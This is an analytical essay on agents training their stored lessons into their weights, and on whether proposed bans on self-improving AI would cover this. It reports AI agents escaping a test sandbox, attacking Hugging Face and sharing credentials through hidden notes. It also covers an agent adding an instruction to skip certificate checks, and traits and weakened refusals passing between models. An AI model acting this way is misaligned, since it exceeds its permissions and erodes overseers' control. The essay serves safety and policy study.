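| Model | Plans with a destructive first action | Runs in which something was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
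| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of a deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second and third rows show that some of the change in planning came from the style of the data, which taught students to act immediately. That part of the change mostly disappeared when the models could investigate, but the student trained by the deletion-prone teacher was still far more destructive than the others.

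Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% on the planning test across training runs. A second model checked the filtered data for hints of deletion and removed one plan in 1,200, but the habit still transferred. The earlier filter may have contributed to this, because it discarded so many of this teacher's plans that the selection of remaining tasks could itself have carried information. Students rarely destroyed anything when the task explicitly forbade it. The habit appeared when the instructions left room for judgement, which is also when an agent relies on its learned lessons.

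Researchers have made some progress on prevention. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a KL penalty that holds the student close to its original behaviour during the first pass through the data, then fades to zero. Across five models, training on number lists raised the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 points with it. When the data were worked maths problems, the penalty reduced this rise from 3.3 points to 0.9 and the average gain in maths accuracy only from 23.0 points to 22.2, although Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain.

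Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that some of this data would shift the weights in a direction related to the teacher's hidden trait. Auditors could look for that pattern, but they would need a reasonable idea of which traits to check for.

### When self-improvement weakens safety

An agent can also lose safe behaviour without a biased teacher or an attacker. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution and tested several published systems for it. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model writes its own programming problems and trains on solving them. When the researchers repeated this training and tested the models every ten steps for 200 steps, safety trended steadily downward. After self-training, an agent that operates a computer carried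 out harmful requests it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

These systems trained to get better at tasks, not to absorb a set of notes, so the results don't apply directly to the 50 MB rule. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started from base versions with no assistant training, so they had less safe behaviour to lose.

Keeping experience in text doesn't guarantee safety either. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve programming tasks for three rounds and summarise its strategies. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents with growing memories became less safe early on and never recovered. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience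 completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that had not, but they also had more safety failures (1,105 in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833).

The damage is easier to reverse while the strategies are in the context than after they are trained into the weights. An overseer can remove them from the context and get back the model that refused 99.4% of harmful requests. Context distillation would train a student to match the model with the strategies, possibly including its weaker refusals. None of these studies tested distillation.

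### What the safeguards leave out

Xu and colleagues want any consolidation system to record where each lesson came from, save every version of the model, block updates that fail its tests, and keep new lessons in adapters that someone can switch off. They call these controls "requirements, not guarantees", and each is incomplete.

Unloading an adapter to remove one lesson also removes every other lesson in it, which in Dennis and colleagues' pipeline would be about 920 facts. Unloading no longer removes the lessons cleanly once the developer has merged the adapter or trained others on top of it, and it leaves in place any notes the agent wrote while the adapter was active.

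Developers can undo a merged adapter or a full update by restoring a saved checkpoint, but they may lose good lessons too. If a false rule enters the weights on 1 March and someone notices on 1 April, restoring the February model discards everything the agent learned in March. The developer can train the good lessons again from the logs, but the agent has spent that month splitting files because of the false rule, and the logs contain many apparently successful examples of it. Chen, Feng and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair material derived from a bad memory, such as these logs, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. They add that one successful attempt proves an attack works, while proof of recovery has to cover every place where the memory could become active again.

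Logging the rehearsal data is easy, and the log is needed to trace a lesson or retrain the model without that lesson. Reviewing the data is harder. At ten seconds per exchange, one person would need 50 hours to read the 18,000 exchanges from a single run of Dennis and colleagues' pipeline. A second model could read them faster but would probably miss a subliminal trait, as the second model in Dang and colleagues' experiment did.

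Testing the model's behaviour before release can catch problems that nobody could see in the data. For the agent in the running example, the tests should include ambiguous tasks, the system prompts it will use, and requests it ought to refuse. Each released version also needs testing. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that unwanted traits could surge and then fade during training, so two models updated on the same data could behave differently depending on when training stopped.

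Frequent updates make it harder to keep a model's checks current. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main problem with updating a released model is losing its certification, not the computing time, because its benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one fixed set of weights. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends changing weights less often than notes, with regression tests around each update. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model that keeps learning could drift into unsafe behaviour after passing its checks. A developer who updates the weights nightly would have to repeat the checks each time or rely on results for a model the agent no longer uses.

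## How proposed bans define self-improvement, and whether a consolidation run falls under them

A ban on self-improving AI could make it illegal for a company to train its coding agent's lessons into the weights every night, depending on the ban's wording. Some proposals would restrict changes to a model's weights. Others concern what a system can do, or AI carrying out AI research, and don't mention weights.

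We can compare the proposed bans by asking whether saving a note counts as self-improvement under each one, whether an automatic update to the weights counts, and whether it matters if a person or the agent starts the update.

### Which texts are law

None of the proposed bans is in force. Some existing laws bear on the question, but they regulate model development without banning self-improvement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, counts later fine-tuning towards the computation threshold that defines a frontier model. It also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines under the EU AI Act address the narrower question of when a company that changes someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider.

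The broadest ban before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in late September 2026. Its full text is public as S. 5493. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention self-improvement. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027.

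Representative Ro Khanna is planning a second ban, the Human Control Over AI Act. He shared a summary with CNBC, but the full text does not seem to be public. As Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the act would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own", until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

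Other congressional texts use similar terms without banning anything. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would make developers of the largest models publish safety plans and reports. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would create an antitrust exemption that lets companies coordinate on AI risks, for instance by agreeing to delay training. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (Whitesides, 2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track the extent to which AI systems do AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents that bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

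The remaining two texts come from advocacy groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the treaty and acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024, and one of its conditions for safety is that no AIs improve other AIs.

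### Does a saved note count?

Adding a line to a notes file clearly isn't a training run under MIRI's treaty. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and adding a note doesn't change them. The treaty also restricts research into the methods used to create frontier models, but its definition of those methods excludes any that don't change a trained model's parameters. This exclusion is the closest these definitions come to exempting external memory, though it covers notes only by implication, since its only example is prompting.

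In their draft, Obernolte and Trahan reach a similar result by defining an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that specify a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. The note about the 50 MB limit is part of the input, so the agent does not change the model when it writes the note.

Their draft might still apply to a memory product. A developer would have to publish a report before deploying a frontier model that is new or has a "substantial modification". That term means a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as a new feature, if it calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving an agent long-term memory for the first time could qualify, but adding each later note would not.

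Roll Call's description of the Sanders–Casar bill refers to a system modifying its own functions, which is ambiguous. In mathematics, a function is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and a note changes only the input. But a system's functions can also mean the things it does, and a note an agent writes itself about file sizes changes how it handles an 80 MB archive. On this everyday reading, most agents with a memory already have the banned capacity.

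Some of the other proposed wording has little to do with weights. Khanna's summary, for example, covers changes to shutdown controls. For many agents, these controls are partly settings in ordinary files, so an agent could break that rule by editing one line of text.

Latta's amendment concerns AI that could "autonomously improve" AI capabilities in a way that creates a reasonable risk of serious harm, such as help with weapons or a loss of human oversight. Notes can contribute to that risk. Shao and colleagues' agent refused far fewer harmful coding requests with its saved strategies in context, although its weights hadn't changed. The rule about file sizes would not meet Latta's test, whether the agent stored it in its notes or its weights.

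### Does an automatic weight update count?

Article II of MIRI's proposed treaty includes fine-tuning in its definition of a training run, so the definition covers nightly consolidation. Consolidation also counts as post-training, which has a lower compute cap than other training. Whether the treaty would permit it depends on how much compute it uses.

The definition of parameters covers whatever specifies how information moves through a neural network, such as weights and biases. That includes an adapter and probably a trained cache. Doc-to-LoRA and CLIK are less clear cases, because their only training run is for the network that writes the adapters, and that run could have finished months before. On a literal reading, an agent could get new weights every night without a training run, unless "learning methods", another phrase in the definition, covers this.

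The If Anyone Builds It treaty could separately restrict research into better ways to consolidate. Its Article VIII covers research that improves the methods for creating frontier models, and Article II includes post-training and data generation among those methods. The treaty's agency would classify each such project as either controlled, which means monitored, or banned. The restricted research also includes training methods optimized for consumer hardware. Dennis and colleagues showed that a consumer graphics card can train an adapter overnight, so further work in that direction might well need permission. Research into better note-taking would not need it, at least under the clause on methods.

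If one reads Obernolte and Trahan's definition literally, a model is a set of weights, so changing a single weight arguably produces a new model. A company that updated a frontier model every night would then have to publish a new report every day, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to do so. But the rest of the draft suggests that a fine-tuned model is still the same model, because its measure of a model's size includes any later fine-tuning that the developer "applies to such model".

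The draft uses two terms for modification, but neither settles whether a consolidation run is covered. A "material modification" is a change to the developer's safety plan. A "substantial modification" is a change in deployment, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability. Switching on nightly consolidation could therefore require one report, while the updates that follow might require none. But the draft also mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that training itself is an example.

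The Sanders–Casar bill applies to AI systems based on what they can do. According to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of six listed traits. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a summary of the bill, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with this ability outright, which is more likely given the wording quoted in Reason. If so, an agent that could train itself would be illegal even if it never did.

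Another of the six traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. An agent that writes its own rehearsal data automates a small part of its own development, but the underlying model may already have this trait. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the underlying model would be illegal with or without consolidation.

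The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. Casar has since called for a separate "skinny bill" to ban the practice, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the existing bill.

Khanna's summary has the same gap. Training the 50 MB rule into a model once is hardly recursive. A loop in which each night's model writes the data for the next one is more plausibly recursive, but that depends on what the word means. In Chen and colleagues' web research experiment, the most stable method made nearly all its gains in the first round. That loop is recursive if the word means feeding each result into the next round, but not if each improvement has to make the next one larger.

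ControlAI's condition looks stricter. *A Narrow Path* limits the policy to "found systems", meaning AI systems that come from mathematical optimization, according to a discussion below its announcement. The policy excludes code that people write, including hand-written AI, which is meant to leave most harmless software alone. A reader replied that ChatGPT's weights also come from optimization, so the definition would cover nearly every useful AI system.

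The reader seems right, and the coding agent's model is a found system too. When the model writes training data that improves its next version, an AI is improving an AI. A company could object that the condition refers to *other* AIs and that its agent is only updating itself, but this defence is weak because the updated model has different weights and the company can run both versions side by side. It is harder to tell whether notes count, because the explanation of the condition doesn't define "improving".

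### Does it matter who starts the update?

An engineer might start a consolidation run after reading the agent's notes, a script might start the same run with nobody watching, or the agent might decide it has learned enough and start the run itself.

MIRI's treaty does not distinguish between these companies. Its definition covers any process that optimizes parameters, and it places duties on countries and the organisations within them.

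The Sanders–Casar bill also puts its duties on people and companies. An agent with access to its own training code probably has the capacity to modify itself, regardless of who normally starts the run. Whether the agent with the 3 a.m. script has that capacity depends on whether the "system" includes the script. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A company that carelessly gave an agent access to its own training code might therefore be liable even if nobody wanted the agent to use it.

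Khanna's phrase "on their own" is the most direct reference to who acts. In Stan's account, however, the phrase applies to changes in objectives and controls, and may not apply to recursive self-improvement. If it does, the ban would prohibit the agent's own run but not the engineer's, and courts would have to decide whether it covers the scheduled run.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft classifies unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. An agent that retrains itself without permission seems to fit this definition, though the drafters may have been thinking of hackers. A run that the company has approved would not count, even if no person starts it.

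Whitesides's proposal would have developers estimate, if NIST asks, how much of the work of building a frontier system was done by AI without human review. The rule would apply only to developers that sign an agreement with NIST to have a system evaluated before deployment. It would not cover a nightly update to a released model unless the company submitted the new version for another evaluation.

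Starting the run is only one of several decisions, and in a system like Ren and colleagues' the agent makes some of the others. None of these definitions covers a run whose decisions are divided in this way.

| Text | Saving a note | Automatic weight update | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty (advocacy) | Not a training run | A training run, with limits by size | Makes no difference |
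| *A Narrow Path* (advocacy) | Unclear, as "improving" has no definition | Probably banned if an AI wrote the data | No provision |
| Sanders–Casar bill (introduced) | Depends on the meaning of "functions" | Capacity is enough, without any update | No provision |
| Khanna bill (planned) | Banned if it changes shutdown or containment controls | Banned if "recursive", which has no definition | Matters for changes to controls, otherwise unclear |
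| Obernolte and Trahan (draft, no ban) | A new memory feature may need a report | Switching it on may need a report | Unauthorized changes are safety incidents |
| Latta (amendment, no ban) | Relevant if it creates a serious risk | Relevant if it creates a serious risk | "Autonomously", which has no definition |
| Whitesides (introduced, no ban) | No provision | Disclosure of AI's role, before release only | Developers may have to estimate work without human review |
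| EU guidelines (under a law in force) | Uses no training computation | Counts by amount of computation | Makes no difference |

### How much computing a nightly run takes

Since MIRI's limits depend on the size of a run, it is worth estimating one. The usual approximation for the number of operations in training is

6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which gives two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 100 million tokens a night, the total is

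6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This estimate is generous for one agent's daily lessons. Dennis and colleagues trained a much smaller model for about 1.5 hours on one data-centre processor. Even at full rated speed, an Nvidia H100 would perform only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time.

Training an adapter takes about a third less computation, because it doesn't require computing gradients for the frozen weights. Many large models also use only part of their weights for each token, and for these the formula should count only that part. On-policy distillation takes more computation. Shenfeld and colleagues' version needed about 2.5 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which would raise the total to 1.5 × 10²⁰.

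Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Countries would have to report runs above 10²² in advance and provide the training code and supervised access to the data. The agency would then have 30 days to respond, or longer if it asked for more time, so runs of that size could not happen nightly. Runs below 10²² would need no approval. The nightly consolidation run is 167 times smaller than that threshold, and the model would have to train on almost 17 billion tokens in one night to reach it.

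The treaty's hardware rules might not cover the nightly run either. A "covered chip cluster" has more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could finish the run in about 2.6 hours, so a company could train an adapter every night on a cluster just below the threshold.

On larger clusters, Scher and colleagues want monitors to first determine whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. That would be difficult with an agent that works by day and consolidates by night, because it would do both on the same chips. In a note to Article VIII, they acknowledge that AI systems don't always fit such categories, and give DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. They also accept that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

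### Are repeated runs added together?

A year of nightly runs uses 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than twice the reporting threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty and about a fifth of the treaty's post-training limit, so whether the company must report the runs depends on whether the threshold applies to each run or to their total.

Neither Article II nor Article IV says whether repeated consolidation runs count separately or together. Article IV applies its limits to "any training run", which most naturally means one run at a time. But its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", where a model trains in many rounds on the results of earlier ones. By the same logic, a consolidation cycle could count as one long run. Scher and colleagues also describe the limits as applying to "total training FLOP", which could mean the total for a run or for a model. As written, the articles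 might let a company avoid the duty to report by stopping the process each morning and starting a new one at night.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft adds training runs together, as California's law does. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the original run and any later training by its developer. According to Stan, who cites a summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, that bill's pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long nightly runs of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would take to reach each threshold if regulators added up only those runs.

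| Threshold | FLOP | Nights to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, reporting | 10²² | 167 |
| MIRI, ban on post-training | 10²³ | 1,667 (4.6 years) |
| MIRI, ban on any training | 10²⁴ | 16,667 (46 years) |
| Sanders–Casar, pause | 10²⁵ | 166,667 (457 years) |
| Obernolte and Trahan, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 1.7 million (about 4,600 years) |

Adding up a single agent's consolidation runs would therefore make little difference outside MIRI's treaty. The thresholds in the two congressional texts apply to whole models, and a leading model will often have passed them before its first consolidation run. For those models, the size of an update is irrelevant, and the question is whether the update counts as further development or as a new model.

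Even a rule that adds runs together has to specify whether to add them by user, by model or by company, because the totals can differ greatly. Suppose an assistant has a million users and trains a separate adapter for each of them every night, using 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per person. Each adapter is far below MIRI's reporting threshold, but the company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one night, five times the treaty's limit for a single training run.

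### When a modifier becomes a provider

The company in the running example could download another developer's open-weight model and add its agent's lessons every night. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties as a provider, such as documenting the training, then cover only what it changed.

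Scher and colleagues put the training compute of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nightly runs of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would take 76 years to reach a third of that, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines substitute a fixed number, which is a third of 10²⁵ for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Nightly runs would pass the lower figure after 556 nights, assuming the Commission treats them as one modification. The lower figure should seldom apply, because a company that knows its model's size and roughly how much text the model trained on can usually estimate the total.

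The test is easy to apply because it measures only computation, not what the model learned. Cortex moved an instruction to be power-seeking into a model's weights with almost no loss, and a small run like that would use far too little computation to make the company a provider.

The one-third test applies to companies that modify someone else's model. If the original provider runs the nightly updates, the guidelines treat those updates as part of the same model's life cycle, even after release. The provider keeps its existing duties for that model and doesn't take on a new set with each update.

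## Does exempting external memory create a two-step route around a ban?

Several of the proposed bans treat notes and weights differently, although none has an explicit exemption for external memory. Suppose a future law forbids AI systems to modify their own weights and does include such an exemption. The argument that the exemption defeats the law goes like this:

1. The law lets an agent store as much experience as it likes outside its weights.
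2. The law also lets companies train models on stored data, because that is ordinary AI development.
3. Training on an agent's stored experience can put most of what the agent learned into its weights.
4. An agent whose experience changes its weights has modified itself, which is what the law forbids.
5. A company can therefore reach the forbidden result through two permitted steps.

Premise 3 is a factual claim, and experiments with Cortex and similar methods support it for many but not all kinds of lesson. The legal dispute is mostly about premise 2.

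### Systems that already take both steps

Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that tries out code and strategies, stores the successful ones and later fine-tunes the model on them. They call the result self-improvement. *Reglos* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, Self-Improving Memory, in which the model rewrites the two prompts that determine which memories it loads before a task and which it stores afterwards. The model then works with the new prompts, and fine-tuning distils the records of that work into its weights.

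The closest published analysis of the two-step route is Turing Post's *Did OpenAI's Agents Start Recursively Self-Improving?*, about a security incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separate agents had also been leaving notes for each other on a file service they could all write to. Later agents found scripts, credentials and work assignments there, so they could build on earlier work.

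Turing Post describes how this could have changed model weights: agents create a shared memory, later agents use it and perform better, their runs earn higher rewards, and training on those runs updates the model behind future agents. OpenAI has said that it trained an internal model while the message board was available, but not whether runs that used the board went into later training. According to Turing Post, the answer determines whether this was shared memory or recursive self-improvement.

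OpenAI didn't notice the board at first. If those runs did enter training, the two-step route operated without anyone choosing it.

Turing Post doesn't discuss a ban or an exemption, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of this route as a legal loophole. The argument and the replies to it therefore have to rest on the proposals' wording and related work.

### The case that the gap is real

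An inspector who examined only the training run or only the agent would not find a violation, because the self-modification comes from connecting the two. The training run would look like any other, since companies routinely train models on records of use, as Cursor does with Composer. The agent would look like a program that writes text files.

Worley makes this point in general terms in the essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, using ideas from control theory. In an open-loop system, the inputs don't depend on the outputs. For example, a toaster with a timer runs for two minutes however brown the bread gets. A closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, uses the results of its actions as input. Worley argues that closed-loop AI is more dangerous because it can get better at pursuing a goal without a person deciding that it should, and proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without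 a training process that has a human in the loop.

One weakness Worley lists for this proposal is that people can easily build a closed-loop system out of two or more open-loop ones. The coding agent and the training program could be combined this way. During the day, the agent writes notes while its weights stay fixed. The training program turns a folder of text into new weights and never uploads a file. A regulator could approve each program separately. But if the company connects the agent's folder to the training program and loads the new weights into the agent, a failed upload today changes the agent tomorrow.

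One reader argues in the comments that feeding a model's output back to it doesn't close a loop unless the system also evaluates how well the output met some objective and feeds that evaluation back. A company that trained on raw logs might escape this stricter definition. But most of the methods that work well either keep only successful runs or train on lessons about what failed and what fixed it. Both carry an evaluation into the weights, as does the note about the 50 MB limit.

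Another reader describes how a chat assistant might soon learn from its own sessions. Other agents would check the assistant's factual statements against trusted sources, store the verified answers in an index, and then train the underlying model on them. The reader presents this two-step route as sensible product design, but warns that if a false fact got into the index, the system would filter out any training data that contradicted it, so later models could never learn the truth.

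The remaining objections concern what would be lost by restricting closed loops. Factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work similarly. Engineers keep these controllers safe by limiting how far and how fast they can change a setting, which suggests regulating the size of a change instead of banning the loop. Another reader objects that the proposal makes AI safer by crippling it. Worley agrees but says a government might choose the policy anyway, and roughly guesses that it would make people 20% safer.

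Worley also concedes that real systems are closed to varying degrees, depending on how much information comes back and how much the system uses it. A legal definition would have to draw a line somewhere in that range.

### The case that there is no gap

The simplest reply is that training on the notes changes the weights, which the law forbids. An exemption for keeping notes would not permit training on them, just as a licence to store explosives doesn't permit setting them off. MIRI's treaty works this way, because its definition of a training run doesn't depend on where the data came from.

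American courts might well agree. In *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark* (1989), a tax case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when a law states a general rule and then an exception, it usually reads the exception narrowly so that the rule keeps working. A company that relied on the memory exemption to defend its training runs would be asking a court to read that exemption very broadly.

This reply works against anyone who relies on the exemption alone, but it is weaker against premise 2. A law against every change to weights would ban all AI training, and none of the proposals goes that far. To permit some training, lawmakers have to say which changes count as *self*-modification. The company would then answer that its engineers designed the process, a script did the training, and the result is a new version of its product.

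Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is, and suggests that where people draw a system's boundaries affects what they think it can do. The nightly run shows how much the boundary matters:

| Boundary of the "self" | What happens during the nightly run |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | Something else changes them, so this is not self-modification |
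| The weights, the notes and the training script | The system modifies itself |
| The company and its software | A company improves its product |

Researchers differ on where to draw the line between a system changing itself and creating a successor. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts a loop as changing itself if it alters any part of the system that runs it, including weights, memory and surrounding software. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI that designs and creates a better AI, which then does the same. On that definition, the improved system is a successor. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have reason to fear a more capable system, even one that came from its own improvement. That argument makes sense only if the AI can't count on the improved version sharing its interests.

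Salvaggio asks whether such loops can work without people. Something has to produce the signal used to judge which changes are better, and revise it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio doubts that a model can do this equally well for every part of its own design. The essay draws on the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which argues that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment, and that the loop can't be better than that signal.

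*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an improvement loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment without any single AI rewriting itself. It says that anyone describing such a loop should specify how much people do and at which points. A law could require companies to specify this for their training runs, which may be more practical for lawmakers than deciding where the self begins and ends.

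### The case that the line is in the wrong place

Some people would say the argument is about the wrong step, because notes alone already change what an agent does. Letta's definition of an agent as weights plus context implies this, and Shao and colleagues' agent became far more willing to write harmful code even though its weights didn't change. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* lists fine-tuning as one of three kinds of agent memory, along with managing the context and retrieving stored text. On that view, a ban on changing weights that exempts notes treats two forms of memory as different things.

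Lasting damage doesn't require training either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent maintained another agent's instructions. Some tasks involved servers that had issued their own security certificates, so no outside party had confirmed their identity. The first agent therefore added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. From then on, the second agent could have connected to an impostor without noticing.

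A system can also repeatedly improve its own memory. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) presents Recuris, in which one agent traces each failure to one or more of four memory components and patches only those. The system keeps a patch if the failed tasks now succeed and performance on a separate set of tasks doesn't fall. The underlying model stays fixed.

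*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement, so updating memories, skills or weights under a fixed rule doesn't qualify. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly separates changes that carry over into later sessions from changes to the update procedure. By this standard, a nightly training run that updates weights with a fixed script is not recursive. An agent that rewrites its own note-taking instructions comes closer, even though it changes only text.

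Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried to measure how strongly memory affects an agent. GPT-4.1-mini started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to release a security fix with incomplete information.

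The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

An overseer who checked only the agent's description would have thought that it was back to normal.

The experiment was small, and a follow-up with two model families is hard to interpret. In the follow-up, 78% or 80% of the change in the meaning of the answers remained after the restoration, depending on the model. But this time the memory was a fixed set of 50 generic technical questions and answers. Almost any extra text in the context can change a model's answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the test can't distinguish that effect from a lasting effect of the edited description.

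Tallam also notes that if someone clears the memory as well, the model receives the same input as at the start, so its behaviour returns to normal apart from random variation. A lesson in the weights is usually harder to remove, which is a good reason to regulate weights more strictly than notes, even if notes are dangerous too.

Tallam's framework has a formula for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

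difficulty = *μ* × *c* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*o* + 0.05).

Here *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* is how strongly it affects behaviour, *r* is how easily someone can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. Tallam's example values, which are illustrative rather than measured, give 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. The example assumes weights change much less often than memory (0.2 against 0.7). If weights changed as often as memory, their figure would rise to 3.15. In this model, then, frequent consolidation makes weights much harder to oversee than notes.

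### Six cases under three kinds of rule

Lawmakers could write the ban in at least three ways. A *weights rule* would prohibit anyone from changing an AI system's weights after its release. An *initiator rule* would prohibit an AI system from initiating changes to its own weights. A *capability rule* would prohibit anyone from operating a system above a set level of ability, however it gained that ability.

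| Case | Weights rule | Initiator rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts its own nightly update | Banned | Banned | Allowed below the set level |
| A script starts the update | Banned | Allowed, unless the script is part of the "system" | Allowed below the set level |
| A person approves each update | Banned | Allowed, if the approval is what starts the run | Allowed below the set level |
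| The developer trains its next model on pooled logs | Allowed, because the model is new | Allowed | The case most likely to exceed the level |
| A network generates an adapter on request | Unclear, because the original weights stay fixed | Banned if the agent makes the request and adapters count as weights | Allowed below the set level |
| Another company trains on the exported memory | Allowed before its model's release, banned afterwards | Allowed | Applies to the other company's model |

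The first three cases can involve the same notes, the same training and identical new weights. An initiator rule treats them differently because it is about who is responsible. Such a rule may be worth having, but it is easy to get around. For example, if a script starts training whenever the notes folder reaches 10,000 lines, the agent can decide when to train by deciding how much to write. The agent has almost the same control if an engineer approves every request it makes.

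Training the next model on pooled logs is the hardest case. It could transfer far more experience than one agent's nightly update, since the logs might come from thousands of agents, yet it also looks the most like normal development. A weights rule that covers only released systems allows it. Extending the rule to new models would stop developers from training on records of how their products perform. A critic of *A Narrow Path* raised a similar dilemma about its condition that no AIs improve other AIs. The critic thought such a rule would be either too unpopular to put into practice or too weak to be useful.

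For generated adapters, the answer depends on how the law defines "weights." A law could cover the adapters that Doc-to-LoRA generates by defining weights as all the trained or generated numbers a model runs with. But under that definition, a company that switched from a French translation adapter to a German one would also be changing its model's weights, so the law would need an exception for adapters that existed at release.

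The word "self" becomes almost useless when memory can be exported, because notes are text and any company can train any model on them. A company can leave the agent that had the experience unchanged and train a different model on its notes. Two companies could even exchange their agents' notes every month, and both would end up with models that had learned from months of work without training any model on its own experience.

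A capability rule avoids the two-step route because it applies equally to notes and weights, but it is hard to decide what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts that improvement will build up across models, tools and the software that connects them, and reports no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the related question of how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement.

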